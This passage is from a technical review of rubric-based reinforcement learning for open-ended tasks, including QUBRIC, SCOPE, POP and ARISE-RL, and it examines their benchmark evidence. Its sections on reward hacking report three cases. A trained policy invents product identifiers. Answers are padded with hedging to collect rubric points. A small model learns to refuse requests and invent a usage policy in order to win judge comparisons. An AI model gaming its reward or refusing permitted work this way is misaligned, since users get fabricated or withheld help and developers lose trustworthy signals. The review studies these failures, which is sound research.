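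Jiang and colleagues give some support to both sides of this argument. They collected ratings from 25 people per item and found that judges and reward models matched human ratings less well on responses that divided the annotators, even when overall quality was similar. This confirms that such tasks are hard to grade. But they worry that models already give people too little variety, and training on queries with a single answer could plausibly make that worse.

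Comparing responses may suit these tasks better than rewriting the queries. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), models wrote responses to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practicing attorneys evaluated them. The ranking from the attorneys' pairwise comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the ranking from their rubric scores.

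That gap probably exaggerates the advantage of comparison. *SoK* (2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, points out that the quality levels came from prompting, which changed every aspect of a response together. Real answers may be strong on one issue and weak on another, and rubrics are meant to pick up such differences. Still, Motwani and colleagues also found that pairwise comparison helped with fiction.

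Zhang and colleagues aim their method at tasks that have no single reference answer but can be broken down into criteria a judge can check in a given scenario. They don't claim that it covers every open task. This scope leaves out much of what makes a story good, although the policy's creative-writing score rose after training.

### Narrowing a query without knowing the answer

As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues took the obvious approach of asking a model to make queries more specific. In one example, a user asked "how much testosterone level are safe in mens". The model turned this into a question about the upper limit of normal for men aged 20 to 50, according to the Endocrine Society's 2018 guideline. The rubric then required the response to give 916 ng/dL and attribute it to the guideline. All four responses sampled from the policy failed all six criteria, so none of the criteria distinguished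 between the responses.

QUBRIC's own rewrite presents the same topic as a case in which a sports medicine consultant finds a morning testosterone level of 1,450 ng/dL in an Olympic powerlifter. One criterion requires the response to rule out natural causes, and two of the four responses meet it. Another requires it to consider testosterone from outside the body, and three responses meet it. Of the 13 criteria, 10 distinguish between the responses.

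Zhang and colleagues attribute the baseline's failure to fabricated references. In their account, the rewriting model makes a query look specific by citing a document that doesn't exist. The rubric writer then has no facts to base its criteria on, so the criteria test whether the response refuses to answer.

The testosterone example doesn't fit this account, because the guideline is real. *Testosterone Therapy in Men With Hypogonadism* (Bhasin, Brito and colleagues) gives 916 ng/dL as an upper limit, but for healthy, non-obese men aged 19 to 39. It also gives 852 ng/dL, for a range that excludes the top 5% of these men instead of the top 2.5%. The query therefore had the wrong age range, and a response that correctly quoted 852 would have failed. The more basic problem for training was that no response contained the 916 figure, and GRPO can't reinforce a fact that the policy never generates.

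Another of the paper's examples fits better. The baseline rewrite asks what a customer demands in a complaint email to a film company, but it doesn't include the email. The rubric requires the response to say that the model has no access to the email and not to specify any resolution. This is reasonable, since a model shouldn't invent the email's contents. All four responses tried to answer anyway, so there was no honest response to reward.

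Four responses are a small sample, so some criteria that appear useless here might have distinguished between the eight rollouts that Zhang and colleagues used in training.

Simple narrowing may also work better than this baseline does. The baseline's instructions contain one example, which turns a question about the benefits of exercise into one about the weekly minimum "according to WHO guidelines". A model that follows this example will naturally cite guidelines. Zhang and colleagues could have used an example without a citation and asked the model to include every document the query mentions. That would have shown more clearly whether the rewriting model needs to know the answer in advance.

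### From key points to a scenario

QUBRIC gives the rewriting model that knowledge. Take the query "Explain how can I do machine learning trading." Four teacher models (GPT-OSS, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) answer it, and the pipeline extracts key points from their responses. A key point is a single piece of knowledge that a full answer should contain. This query has four:

- preventing look-ahead bias, where a model tested on past prices has already used information from later dates
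- allowing for transaction costs
- building useful inputs from market data
- avoiding overfitting to historical patterns

Queries on which the teachers disagree get priority for rewriting. Disagreement may mean that a query has many good answers, but it may also mean that one of the teachers is wrong.

The rewriting model selects one or two key points, here only look-ahead bias. These must form the only valid core answer to the new query. Zhang and colleagues call this the uniqueness requirement. Without it, the rubric writer would again have to guess which good answer to reward.

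Next, the model builds a scenario in which the policy has to work out the key point. In the scenario, a trader's model is 95% accurate on historical data but loses money in live trading. Its inputs are recent daily closing prices, and the code processes the whole price history before splitting it into training and test data. The new query asks what the most likely flaw is and how to restructure the code.

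Other rewritten queries may include two to four competing explanations, each with a detail that rules it out. They may also limit the response to a few sentences, so the policy can't earn points by mentioning every possibility.

A further prompt then checks the new query on four points:

1. The selected key points still answer it correctly.
2. The scenario doesn't give the answer away.
3. The details are consistent with one another.
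4. The difficulty is at the intended level.

Zhang and colleagues discard any query that fails a check. They don't mention a person checking the key points, so a mistake shared by the teachers could pass through the whole process.

The trading query shows how hard it is to write a query with only one reasonable answer. Transaction costs, one of the original key points, can also turn accurate predictions into losses, though the scenario doesn't mention them. Look-ahead bias is the better answer because the scenario describes how it could arise, but a response that reasonably blames costs would still fail.

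Rewriting also reduces how much of the subject a query covers. The user wanted an introduction to trading with machine learning, but the new query tests only one mistake. The same would happen to the parent's question about fever if the rewrite described a child who is hard to wake and asked what to do first. The rubric could check precisely for urgent care, but the query wouldn't train the policy to give advice about fluids or aspirin. A developer could cover more of the subject by writing several scenarios from different key points, but would then have more queries to build and grade.

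### Turning the gap between two responses into criteria

Qwen3-235B writes the rubric by comparing two responses to the new query, one from a teacher and a weaker one from the policy. It first turns any explicit instructions, such as a word limit, into criteria. It then adds criteria for what the teacher's response contains and the policy's lacks, and for what both contain. Finally, it splits broad criteria into smaller ones. Critical criteria have a weight of 3 and optional ones a weight of 1.

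For the trading query, one criterion requires the response to identify look-ahead bias or data leakage as the main flaw and to explain that processing all the data before the split lets future information into the training inputs. This criterion combines two requirements, although the instructions call for one per criterion. A response that names the flaw without explaining it meets only one of them, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often give full credit in such cases.

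Basing the criteria on the gap between the two responses focuses them on what the policy can't yet do, but it assumes that the teacher's response is better wherever they differ. If the teacher tends to use a certain tool or always adds a long list of precautions, that habit may become a criterion. Criteria for content in both responses are less useful for learning, because the policy already tends to meet them, though they may stop it from dropping something essential.

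In the last step, the initial policy answered each query, the judge graded its responses, and Zhang and colleagues kept only the query-rubric pairs with a pass rate between 20% and 50%. They reasoned that the policy would learn easier pairs almost immediately, while harder ones would give too few rewards and contain more noise. The range also had to leave enough data for their training budget, and it left 8,000 pairs. A pass rate in this range doesn't guarantee that responses to the same query will get different rewards.

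### Constitutive and presupposing criteria

QUBRIC rewrites queries mainly to make constitutive criteria possible. A criterion is constitutive if its text contains everything the judge needs to grade the response. For example, with "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding", the judge only has to check whether the response gives that explanation. A presupposing criterion requires the judge to know the answer already. With "gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands when freezing", the judge has to decide what is accurate. Many criteria fall between the two.

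Other researchers make nearly the same distinction. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* rejects the criterion "mentions the capital city of Canada" and accepts a version that names Ottawa. Aich and colleagues use the term "ungrounded verification" for criteria that require a factual check but don't provide the means to do it. One example is "totals are correct" for 30 invoices, with no list of the correct totals.

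There is fairly good evidence that putting the answer in the rubric helps the judge. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared judges on exam questions. With a rubric, small judges gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and nearly all of the benefit came from the official answer. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less with one another. However, the queries that developers use rubrics for often have no official answer.

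Zhang and colleagues tested the distinction on their own criteria by comparing four judges with Claude Sonnet 4. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.72 for constitutive criteria and 0.61 for presupposing ones. All four judges agreed with Sonnet less on presupposing criteria, but only 59 of the 5,386 criteria were of that type. Because every judge graded the same 59, a few unusual criteria could have affected all four results.

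Agreement between judges also doesn't prove that they are right. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model clarify the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, this raised the judges' agreement with one another by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while clarifying the same number of other parts had almost no effect. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not improve. On medical conversations and casual dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. A higher kappa is therefore weak evidence of a better rubric. The result doesn't count directly against rewriting queries, because Han and Kim edited only the rubrics.

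A constitutive criterion can still check for one imagined answer. In the rewritten Angular query, a developer building a profile editor for a healthcare application has to deal with a security audit. One criterion requires the program to manage the form with "signals", an Angular feature. A judge can check this easily, but nothing in the scenario as quoted requires them, and other ways of managing a form are valid. In the rewritten complaint query, the response must offer a full refund plus compensation for lost revenue, although a sensible manager might offer something else. *Rubricon*'s inverse test would probably remove both criteria.

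The criterion about signals separates responses by Zhang and colleagues' count, because one of four responses met it. A weakness of the comparison between 10 of 13 and 0 of 6 is that the count shows whether GRPO would have something to learn from, but not whether the responses that pass are better than those that fail.

Constitutive criteria also make the rubric writer, rather than the judge, responsible for accuracy. If a teacher's response contains a false claim and the rubric writer copies it into the rubric, a judge that follows the rubric will reward the mistake. With a presupposing criterion, a knowledgeable judge could notice the mistake.

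Removing presupposing criteria automatically may be difficult. Aich and colleagues introduced one kind of fault at a time into 60 rubrics written by human experts, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault. It did not recognize ungrounded verification in any of the 60 rubrics that contained it. QUBRIC instructs its rubric writer to include the details needed for grading, which may be easier than detecting afterwards that they are missing.

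### One reward from global and query-level criteria

The criteria written for one query are its query-level criteria. Zhang and colleagues combine them with global criteria, which apply to every query and cover safety, factual accuracy and formatting. The reward for response $y$ to query $q$ is

$$R(q,y) = 0.3\,\frac{\sum_{g} w_g\, r_g(y)}{\sum_{g} w_g} \;+\; 0.7\,\frac{\sum_{k} w_k\, r_k(q,y)}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

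Each fraction is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. The index $g$ runs over the global criteria and $k$ over the query-level ones. The judge's grade, $r$, is 0 or 1.

Suppose a query has two critical criteria and one optional one, so the weights add up to 7. A response that meets every global criterion, one critical criterion and the optional one earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.70. A response that meets half of the global criteria by weight and both critical criteria, but not the optional one, earns 0.15 + 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.75. Meeting the critical criteria can therefore make up for quite poor general behavior.

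Even when a bad rewrite makes every response fail, the global part of the formula lets rewards differ by up to 0.3, although Zhang and colleagues write that training then receives no reward signal. If some responses are better formatted than others, GRPO will reinforce the formatting. Dividing by the standard deviation would give formatting as much weight as a difference in content, so the policy could learn only about layout from a query about testosterone.

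Factual accuracy is a global criterion that can't easily be constitutive, because one sentence can't list the facts for every possible query. The judge has to rely on its own knowledge to grade accuracy, even if every query-level criterion contains its answer.

The judge grades each criterion separately and looks for concepts rather than exact terms, so it accepts "SA/V ratio" for "surface-area-to-volume ratio". The judge may also give credit for something a response directly implies, but not for something the judge would have to fill in itself. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often get this distinction wrong, so a judge can still misgrade even constitutive criteria.

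Zhang and colleagues build the queries and rubrics before RL begins and keep them fixed during training. This avoids the extra work of Rezaei and colleagues' method, which writes new criteria at every step. But the criteria describe the gap between the teacher and the initial policy, and that gap changes as the policy learns.

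## What QUBRIC's experiments show

Zhang and colleagues started from an SFT version of Qwen2.5-32B and trained it on the 8,000 query-rubric pairs that passed their filter. Training lasted 60 steps, with 128 queries per step and eight rollouts per query. Qwen3-235B, which was one of the four teachers and had written the rubrics, also judged the rollouts. For comparison, they trained the same model on the original queries, with rubrics also written by Qwen3-235B.

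The main test was the "hard prompts" part of Arena-Hard, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The SFT baseline scored 71.0. RL on the original queries lowered the score to 68.6, and RL on QUBRIC's queries raised it to 76.5. This is the most direct test of query choice in the research on rubric rewards, though the rubrics changed too, which is hard to avoid when every query needs its own rubric.

Arena-Hard's hard prompts are an odd choice for measuring progress on open-ended tasks. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, counts 253 coding and 247 mathematics queries among them, and a program could check the answers to many such queries. On IFEval, which uses programs to check whether a response follows instructions such as word limits, QUBRIC lowered the score from 84.0 to 82.3. Every variant of the method that Zhang and colleagues tried also scored below 84.0, so rewriting the queries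 probably didn't cause the drop.

### Which parts of the method matter

Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to find out where the gain came from. The last column shows results on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations.

| Version | Hard prompts | Creative writing | IFEval | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full QUBRIC | 76.5 | 58.9 | 82.3 | 44.5 |
| Queries reworded but not narrowed | 67.1 | 51.6 | 82.3 | 44.6 |
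| Scenarios written without key points | 73.6 | 57.4 | 78.5 | 42.9 |
| No pass-rate filter | 69.7 | 56.1 | 82.8 | 43.2 |
| Criteria written from the teacher's response alone | 71.1 | 53.9 | 82.7 | 44.2 |

Queries reworded for clarity gave a lower hard-prompt score than the originals. The scenarios worked better, putting the policy 2.6 points above the SFT baseline even without key points. Adding key points raised the score by another 2.9 points.

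This result fits poorly with the paper's claim that, without key points, fabricated references leave the policy no reward to learn from. That evidently happens with some queries, such as the one about the complaint email. But the policy still gained 2.6 points, so many of the ungrounded scenarios must have given it a reward it could learn from.

Removing the filter lowered the score by 6.8 points, nearly as much as leaving out the scenarios. The unfiltered rewrites scored only 1.1 points above the original queries. So rewriting, the most elaborate part of the method, added little without a pass-rate filter much like those developers already use in RLVR. The filter was also not enough to make the reworded queries effective, assuming that run kept it.

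Writing the criteria from the teacher's response alone lowered the policy's score by 5.4 points, back to the level of the SFT baseline. This agrees with Rezaei and colleagues, who also got better criteria from comparing two responses than from inspecting one. But all these figures come from single runs, so the order of the middle rows could easily change if the experiments were repeated.

### Gains in law and ethics

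Zhang and colleagues also tested the policy on three benchmarks of legal, moral and narrative reasoning, although they had trained it only on instruction-following queries. The average score rose from 56.41 to 62.72, again in single runs. The score on PLawBench, a test of practical legal work, rose most, from 54.0 to 62.8. The other two scores rose by about five points on average.

On PLawBench, the score for drafting legal documents rose by 12.6 points and the score for advising members of the public by 10.7. The score for analyzing cases, which depends more on knowing the law, rose by only 3.2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy learned a more structured way of reasoning rather than new subject knowledge.

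The finer breakdown supports them only in part. On the moral test, *MoReBench*, the score for the logic of the reasoning rose by 7.2 points and the score for harmless recommendations by 1.4, though the harmlessness score started at 82.7 and had less room to improve. In the legal case analyses, however, the largest gain was for citing the right statutes, which is mostly a matter of knowledge. That score rose by 3.8 points, compared with 3.7 for reasoning and 2.1 for reaching the right conclusion.

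Some of these gains may come from the policy learning to cover more of the points a rubric might contain, rather than giving better answers overall. PLawBench and MoReBench both grade responses against rubrics, so such a policy would score higher on both. Mahmoud and colleagues saw something similar in their medical run with the strong judge, where the panel mostly preferred the trained model when judging with the rubric and the original model when judging without it. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison of the legal or moral answers without a rubric.

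### A newer judge and a smaller gain

After the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 was no longer available, and Zhang and colleagues switched to Sonnet 4.6 for evaluation. They used it to test other pass-rate ranges, other training judges and a second policy, GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model from a different family:

| Policy and training | Hard prompts | Creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
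| Qwen2.5-32B, SFT baseline | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| QUBRIC as in the main experiment | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Pass rates of 10–30% | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| Pass rates of 40–60% | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B as training judge | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 as training judge | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, before QUBRIC | 58.8 | 40.2 | 41.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, after 90 steps of QUBRIC | 63.6 | 51.6 | 48.4 |

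With Sonnet 4.6 as the judge instead of Sonnet 4, the gain on hard prompts falls from 5.5 points to 2.6, and the gain on PLawBench falls from 8.8 to 4.2. Zhang and colleagues warn that scores from the two judges are not comparable and that readers should compare only within a table. That is a good reason to ignore the change in score levels, but not the smaller gains, since each gain is a comparison within a table. On hard prompts, the SFT baseline scores 2.4 points lower under the new judge, and the QUBRIC policy scores 5.3 points lower. Perhaps some feature of the trained policy's answers raised their scores under Sonnet 4 but doesn't under Sonnet 4.6.

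QUBRIC's gain of 2.6 points is probably larger than the noise from judging. Yorke ran the same GPT-4.1 judge several times on two models' fixed answers to the 500 hard prompts. The overall score moved by about one point between runs, although the winner-or-tie outcome changed on about a fifth of the prompts. Replacing GPT-4.1 with a Claude model lowered the score by about four points. Yorke's figures don't include the variation between training runs, which could be larger than the noise from judging.

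By the same standard, most of the differences between QUBRIC's own settings are too small to interpret. Zhang and colleagues conclude that using a filter matters much more than its exact range. They're probably right, but they measured the 6.8-point loss from omitting the filter with the old judge, and the differences of about one point between ranges with the new judge. The harder range also left only 3,500 pairs.

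QUBRIC's 7.9-point lead over the policy trained on the original queries is the best evidence for rewriting queries, but it comes from one run of each policy and from the earlier judge's scores. Zhang and colleagues didn't evaluate the original-query policy under the newer judge, Sonnet 4.6, whose estimate of the other main gain was half the earlier judge's.

The results for GLM-4.5-Air are more encouraging. It gained 4.8 points on hard prompts and 11.4 on creative writing, and its scores were still rising when training ended. Zhang and colleagues had written the criteria around one model's weaknesses and filtered the pairs by that model's pass rates, so the data might not have helped a different model. GLM-4.5-Air's gains also make it less likely that the smaller Qwen gain was due to chance alone.

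### Did better queries reduce reward hacking?

QUBRIC's training judge made the kind of mistake that policies exploit. Zhang and colleagues had a strong language model grade 100 criteria as a reference, and compared the judges with it. Their table of errors includes these four:

| Judge | Agreement with reference | Unearned credits | Earned credits withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (used in training) | 83% | 16 | 1 |
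| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75% | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 1 | 18 |

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training rewards, finds that rubric judges are mostly too lenient. Qwen and DeepSeek fit this pattern, but the two Claude models are too strict. No human graded any of the 100 criteria, and Zhang and colleagues leave human grading to future work. On constitutive criteria, agreement with Sonnet 4 (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.63 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.83 for the closely related Sonnet 4.6.

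Training with Sonnet 4.6, a stricter judge than Qwen3-235B, gave slightly lower scores, even though Sonnet 4.6 was also the evaluation judge and might have been expected to favor a policy trained on its scores. If the policy trained with Qwen3-235B had exploited that judge's leniency, the stricter judge should have produced a better policy, so the result is mild evidence that judge error did little damage here. The comparison isn't clean, because Zhang and colleagues noticed that Sonnet 4.6 rewarded longer responses, which more often ran into the length limit at test time.

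QUBRIC's runs, at sixty steps, may have been too short for much damage to occur. In the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy trained with a weak judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and then declined, although steps in the two projects are not the same size.

#### The gap between training and validation

Zhang and colleagues base their own case on the gap between the reward on training queries and the reward on held-out validation queries. The gap reached 0.07 with QUBRIC's queries, compared with 0.28 to 0.31 with the original queries and with simple narrowing. In those two cases, the validation reward also fell or stalled, which they describe as reward overfitting rather than real improvement.

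However, a small gap can't rule out reward hacking, because a trick that fools the judge on training queries may work just as well on new ones. Detecting that would require grading the same responses with other judges.

The explanation for the large gap is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues say that rubrics for the original queries mostly check specific facts, so the policy memorizes answers to its training queries. But 60 steps of 128 queries use 7,680 queries, less than one pass through 8,000 pairs. If the comparison runs had the same budget, the policy never saw a training query twice, so it could not have benefited from memorizing an answer. It could still have learned habits that suited some queries more than others, but to judge that, one would need to know how the training and validation queries differed.

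A second problem is that the policies were probably not validated on the same queries. In the run on original queries, the validation criteria for reasoning and for staying within scope each had a weight of 2. In the QUBRIC run, content criteria had a weight of 3 and format criteria a weight of 1. This suggests that each policy was graded on new queries of its own kind, with their own rubrics, which is a reasonable way to measure a gap within one run but doesn't provide a common test for comparing the runs.

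QUBRIC's unequal weights may explain part of the result. On the original queries, the policy wrote more elaborate answers, which met more of the reasoning criteria, but the share of scope criteria they met fell by 30 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues credit the unequal weights with resolving this conflict. If they are right, changing the weights on the original rubrics might also have helped, without any new queries, and testing this would have taken little extra work.

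#### Longer answers

Responses to the original queries grew by 56% during training, from about 14,000 to 22,000 characters, and used 114% more hedging language. Zhang and colleagues think the policy was padding its answers to collect points. By contrast, they say responses to QUBRIC's queries "stay concise", at about 3,000 characters before training and 5,000 after.

Those rounded figures imply growth of about two thirds, which is no less than with the original queries. The difference in absolute length was there from the start, when the two policies were still the same model, so it must come from QUBRIC's queries, which often limit the answer to a few sentences. Short answers reduce how much reward a policy can gain by padding, but the lengths don't show that the policy trained on QUBRIC's queries was less inclined to pad. Asking both trained policies the same new questions, without a length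 limit, would show whether it was.

#### Invented products

The clearest case of reward hacking in the paper comes from a separate experiment on shopping advice. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy for 400 steps on 3,000 shopping queries and tested it on 200 conversations from a private benchmark. They varied only the reward. Helpfulness in the table is the average of three measures, and the other columns are error rates in percent:

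| Reward | Helpfulness | Repeated recommendations | Invented product identifiers | Products from the wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checks only | 54.8 | 2.8 | 11.3 | 0.6 |
| Query-level criteria | 69.7 | 13.2 | 29.5 | 3.5 |
| Query-level and 5 global criteria | 68.8 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Query-level and 18 global criteria | not reported | 1.3 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The policy trained with query-level criteria alone scored highest on helpfulness, with a gain of 15 points, but its rate of invented product identifiers more than doubled. A customer who asks for a light laptop under $800 might get a list that seems to meet every requirement but includes identifiers that belong to no product. The query-level rubrics rewarded relevant recommendations but didn't penalize fabricated ones.

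Adding five global criteria aimed at these errors lowered the rate to 7.7%, lower than with exact checks, and reduced helpfulness by less than a point. Helpfulness was about the same whether the global criteria made up 10% or 30% of the reward, but it fell when they made up half.

The full set of 18 criteria worked better still, but each criterion needs a separate call to the judge for every rollout. With 8 queries per step and 32 rollouts per query, the 13 extra criteria would add 3,328 calls to each step, so the main shopping experiments used only five.

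This is good evidence that a few general criteria can stop a particular hack once developers know about it. It isn't evidence about the choice of queries, because Zhang and colleagues compared kinds of query only in the instruction-following experiment. If anything, it suggests that even carefully built query-level rubrics allow hacks that have to be prevented by other means.

#### Fooling the evaluation judge

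A high Arena-Hard score doesn't rule out hacking either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B with a judge that reasons before it scores. The model learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and declare its refusal appropriate. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing queries, these responses beat those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons, which put the small model above some leading models of the time.

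Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, twenty times as many as QUBRIC, and there is no evidence that QUBRIC's policy does anything so blatant. But the example shows that a high score on this test guarantees little. A much better check would be to have a panel like that of Mahmoud and colleagues compare QUBRIC's policy with the one trained on the original queries, with and without the rubrics.

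### Whose knowledge is the policy learning?

The teacher models influence QUBRIC's policy through both the queries and the rubrics, so some of the gain may come from the teachers' knowledge or style. Developers could pass these on with less compute by training the policy to imitate the teachers' answers.

The run on original queries partly answers this objection. Its rubrics also drew on a teacher's response, and the policy still did worse than the SFT baseline, so a teacher's knowledge in the rubric isn't enough by itself. But only the full method puts key points into the queries. Fine-tuning the SFT baseline on the teachers' answers to the rewritten queries and comparing the result with QUBRIC would separate the two explanations. *Chasing the Tail* included an imitation run of this kind for its own method.

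Changing the teachers would help too. Zhang and colleagues say that rebuilding the dataset with a different teacher would be too expensive, and they varied the training judge instead. One of the teachers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is from the same family as both evaluation judges. If models in a family rate similar styles highly, the evaluation may favor a policy that has learned some of that teacher's style.

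### Training on questions nobody asked

QUBRIC's scenarios are much narrower than the requests they come from. Training on thousands of these scenarios could produce a policy that is good at case studies but worse at ordinary requests.

The results give some reason not to worry much that the policy now gives narrower answers to broad questions. Arena-Hard's queries come from real users, and the largest legal gains were in drafting documents and giving advice, which are open tasks. GLM-4.5-Air gained most in creative writing, where queries don't have one valid core answer. However, all of these scores are averages and depend on language-model judges, so they can't show whether answers have become narrower. Human raters could check that with a few hundred ordinary requests.

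No other group seems to have published a replication yet. The GLM-4.5-Air run comes closest, but it reused the same queries, rubrics and evaluation judge. The smallest useful replication would repeat two runs, one on the original queries and one on the rewritten queries, several times each, with an evaluation judge unrelated to the teachers.

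## Models that write their own queries and rubrics

QUBRIC's rewritten queries target the weaknesses of the initial policy, so they become less useful as the policy improves. Several teams have instead used a model to write new queries throughout training. An early example for open-ended requests is eva, which Ye and colleagues published in November 2024. It had two players. One created new queries from existing ones, and the other answered them and learned from preferences between its answers. A separate reward model scored the answers, so eva did not need a rubric for each new query.

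*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate reward model with rubrics. A frozen copy of the starting model writes the rubrics and grades the answers, so training needs neither human-written queries nor a stronger model.

### How SCOPE works

SCOPE uses three copies of one model. The challenger writes queries, the solver answers them, and the judge writes rubrics, grades answers and rejects bad queries. The solver is the policy that developers want to improve. Training changes the challenger and the solver, but the judge stays fixed.

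Each iteration trains the challenger first:

1. The challenger reads a Wikipedia article, makes one to three searches for related material and writes a query. It may be a question, or a request for a summary, a plan or a piece of writing.
2. The judge rejects the query if it doesn't make clear which person, place or thing it concerns, or if it has nothing to do with the article.
3. The judge writes three to five criteria, using the query and the documents.
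4. The solver, which can search but doesn't receive the challenger's documents, answers the query eight times, and the judge grades the answers.
5. GRPO updates the challenger.

The challenger's reward is

$$R_C = 0.5\, r_{\text{format}} + \mathbb{1}[\text{query accepted}]\cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\bar g - 0.5|}{0.5}\right)$$

Here $r_{\text{format}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the challenger followed the required structure, and $\bar g$ is the average share of criteria that the solver's answers meet. A well-formatted query earns the challenger 1.5 if the solver averages 0.5, and 1.1 if it averages 0.3. It earns only the 0.5 for format if the solver's answers all meet every criterion, if none meets any, or if the judge rejects the query.

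The second stage trains the solver. The updated challenger writes new queries, the judge screens them, and the solver answers each one four times. Kwan and colleagues keep queries with an average score between 0.2 and 0.8 until they have about 5,000, then train the solver on them for 20 steps. Its reward is

$$R_S = L(a)\, g + 0.5\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{search}}$$

where $g$ is the share of criteria that the answer $a$ meets, and $r_{\text{search}}$ grows with the number of searches, up to three. The factor $L(a)$ penalizes length. It is 1 for answers of up to 1,024 tokens and falls smoothly to 0.05 at 2,048. At 1,536 tokens it is 0.525, so an answer that meets 80% of the criteria earns 0.42 for them instead of 0.8.

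As the solver improves, the challenger has to write harder queries to keep the average near 0.5. After one iteration, a challenger given an article about the cargo ship El Faro wrote a query about which hurricane the ship was near when it sank and how many of the crew died. After three iterations, it wrote one about whether the loss was an unavoidable storm casualty or a preventable failure. Answering that well requires finding out what the accident investigation concluded.

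Kwan and colleagues chose a target average of 0.5 because rewards can vary most there. But as with QUBRIC's pass-rate filter, an average in the right range doesn't guarantee that rewards vary at all.

The rubrics also include facts that the query doesn't mention, to give the solver a reason to search. For example, one query asks for a summary of the events behind an arena project in Bellevue, Washington, and a criterion requires the answer to say that the developer bought a basketball franchise for $125,000 in 2003. A good summary could leave out that purchase, and it would lose points. QUBRIC rewrites queries largely to avoid criteria like this.

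### Fresh queries compared with a fixed set

For their main comparison, Kwan and colleagues trained the same models on about 9,000 fixed queries, which Shao and colleagues had used for DR Tulu. Stronger models had written the rubrics for these queries, but the same frozen judge graded the answers. The first row for each model gives the average over eight open-ended benchmarks, including one for creative writing. The short-answer score is an average over seven other tests.

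| Model | Test | Before RL | Fixed queries | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-ended average | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| | Creative writing | 8.5 | 11.9 | 13.9 |
| | Short answers | 45.9 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Open-ended average | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| | Creative writing | 24.9 | 21.0 | 28.4 |
| | Short answers | 54.0 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Open-ended average | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |
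| | Creative writing | 14.8 | 12.8 | 18.7 |
| | Short answers | 40.0 | 48.6 | 49.2 |

SCOPE roughly matches training on the fixed queries, on average across the open-ended tasks. This is a good result for a method that needs no collected queries, though part of the gain over the starting models comes from learning to use the search tool in the first iteration.

The clearest difference is in creative writing, where the fixed queries made two of the three models worse. SCOPE's advantage here seems to come from its mix of queries and may have little to do with self-play. Its queries include requests for essays and reports, while the fixed set consists of search, scholarly, medical and science questions. When Kwan and colleagues removed the requests for essays and reports, Qwen3-8B's creative-writing score fell from 28.4 to 20.3, about the same as with the fixed queries.

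Removing any one of the four query types lowered the overall average by 1.6 to 3.1 points. On HealthBench, however, all four reduced mixes scored higher than the full mix (28.9 to 30.9, compared with 28.1). If these differences are more than noise, a different mix might be better for training a medical model.

Kwan and colleagues also tested whether the challenger has to keep learning. They froze it after the first iteration, when Qwen3-8B's average was 39.7. Two iterations later the average was 40.5, compared with 43.1 when the challenger kept training. The solver's average score on the frozen challenger's queries had risen to 0.71, so many of those queries had become too easy. This is fairly good evidence for adapting the queries, although it comes from one model.

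The frozen challenger still wrote new queries, so this experiment doesn't test a fixed set either. A direct test would be to save the roughly 15,000 queries from a SCOPE run, with their rubrics, and train a new solver on them in random order. If the new solver did as well as the original, developers could reuse one such dataset instead of training a challenger each time.

### Other ways to divide the work

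*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) introduces POP, which came out in April, a month before SCOPE. POP also uses one model in every role, but does not reward it for writing good queries. The model reads a document, such as a medical article or a book abstract, and writes a query and a reference answer. It then answers the query up to 32 times without seeing the document, writes a rubric with the document in view, and grades the answers. Direct preference optimization trains it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

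ARISE-RL, from September, gives the query writer more control. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ARISE-RL*, a different team from QUBRIC's, train agents that search the web, plan trips and place orders. One model, the generator, first calls the real tools and then writes both the query and its rubric. The solver attempts the query eight times. If $c$ attempts succeed, the generator earns

$$R_G = R_{\text{tool}}\, R_{\text{format}} \left(1 + 2\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|c-4|}{4}\right)\right)$$

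The first two factors are each 0 or 1, and together they require at least one real tool result, a query and a non-empty rubric. The reward is 3 when four attempts succeed and 1 when all succeed or all fail. An attempt succeeds only if it meets every criterion, so four successes guarantee that the solver's rewards differ between attempts. SCOPE's average does not guarantee this.

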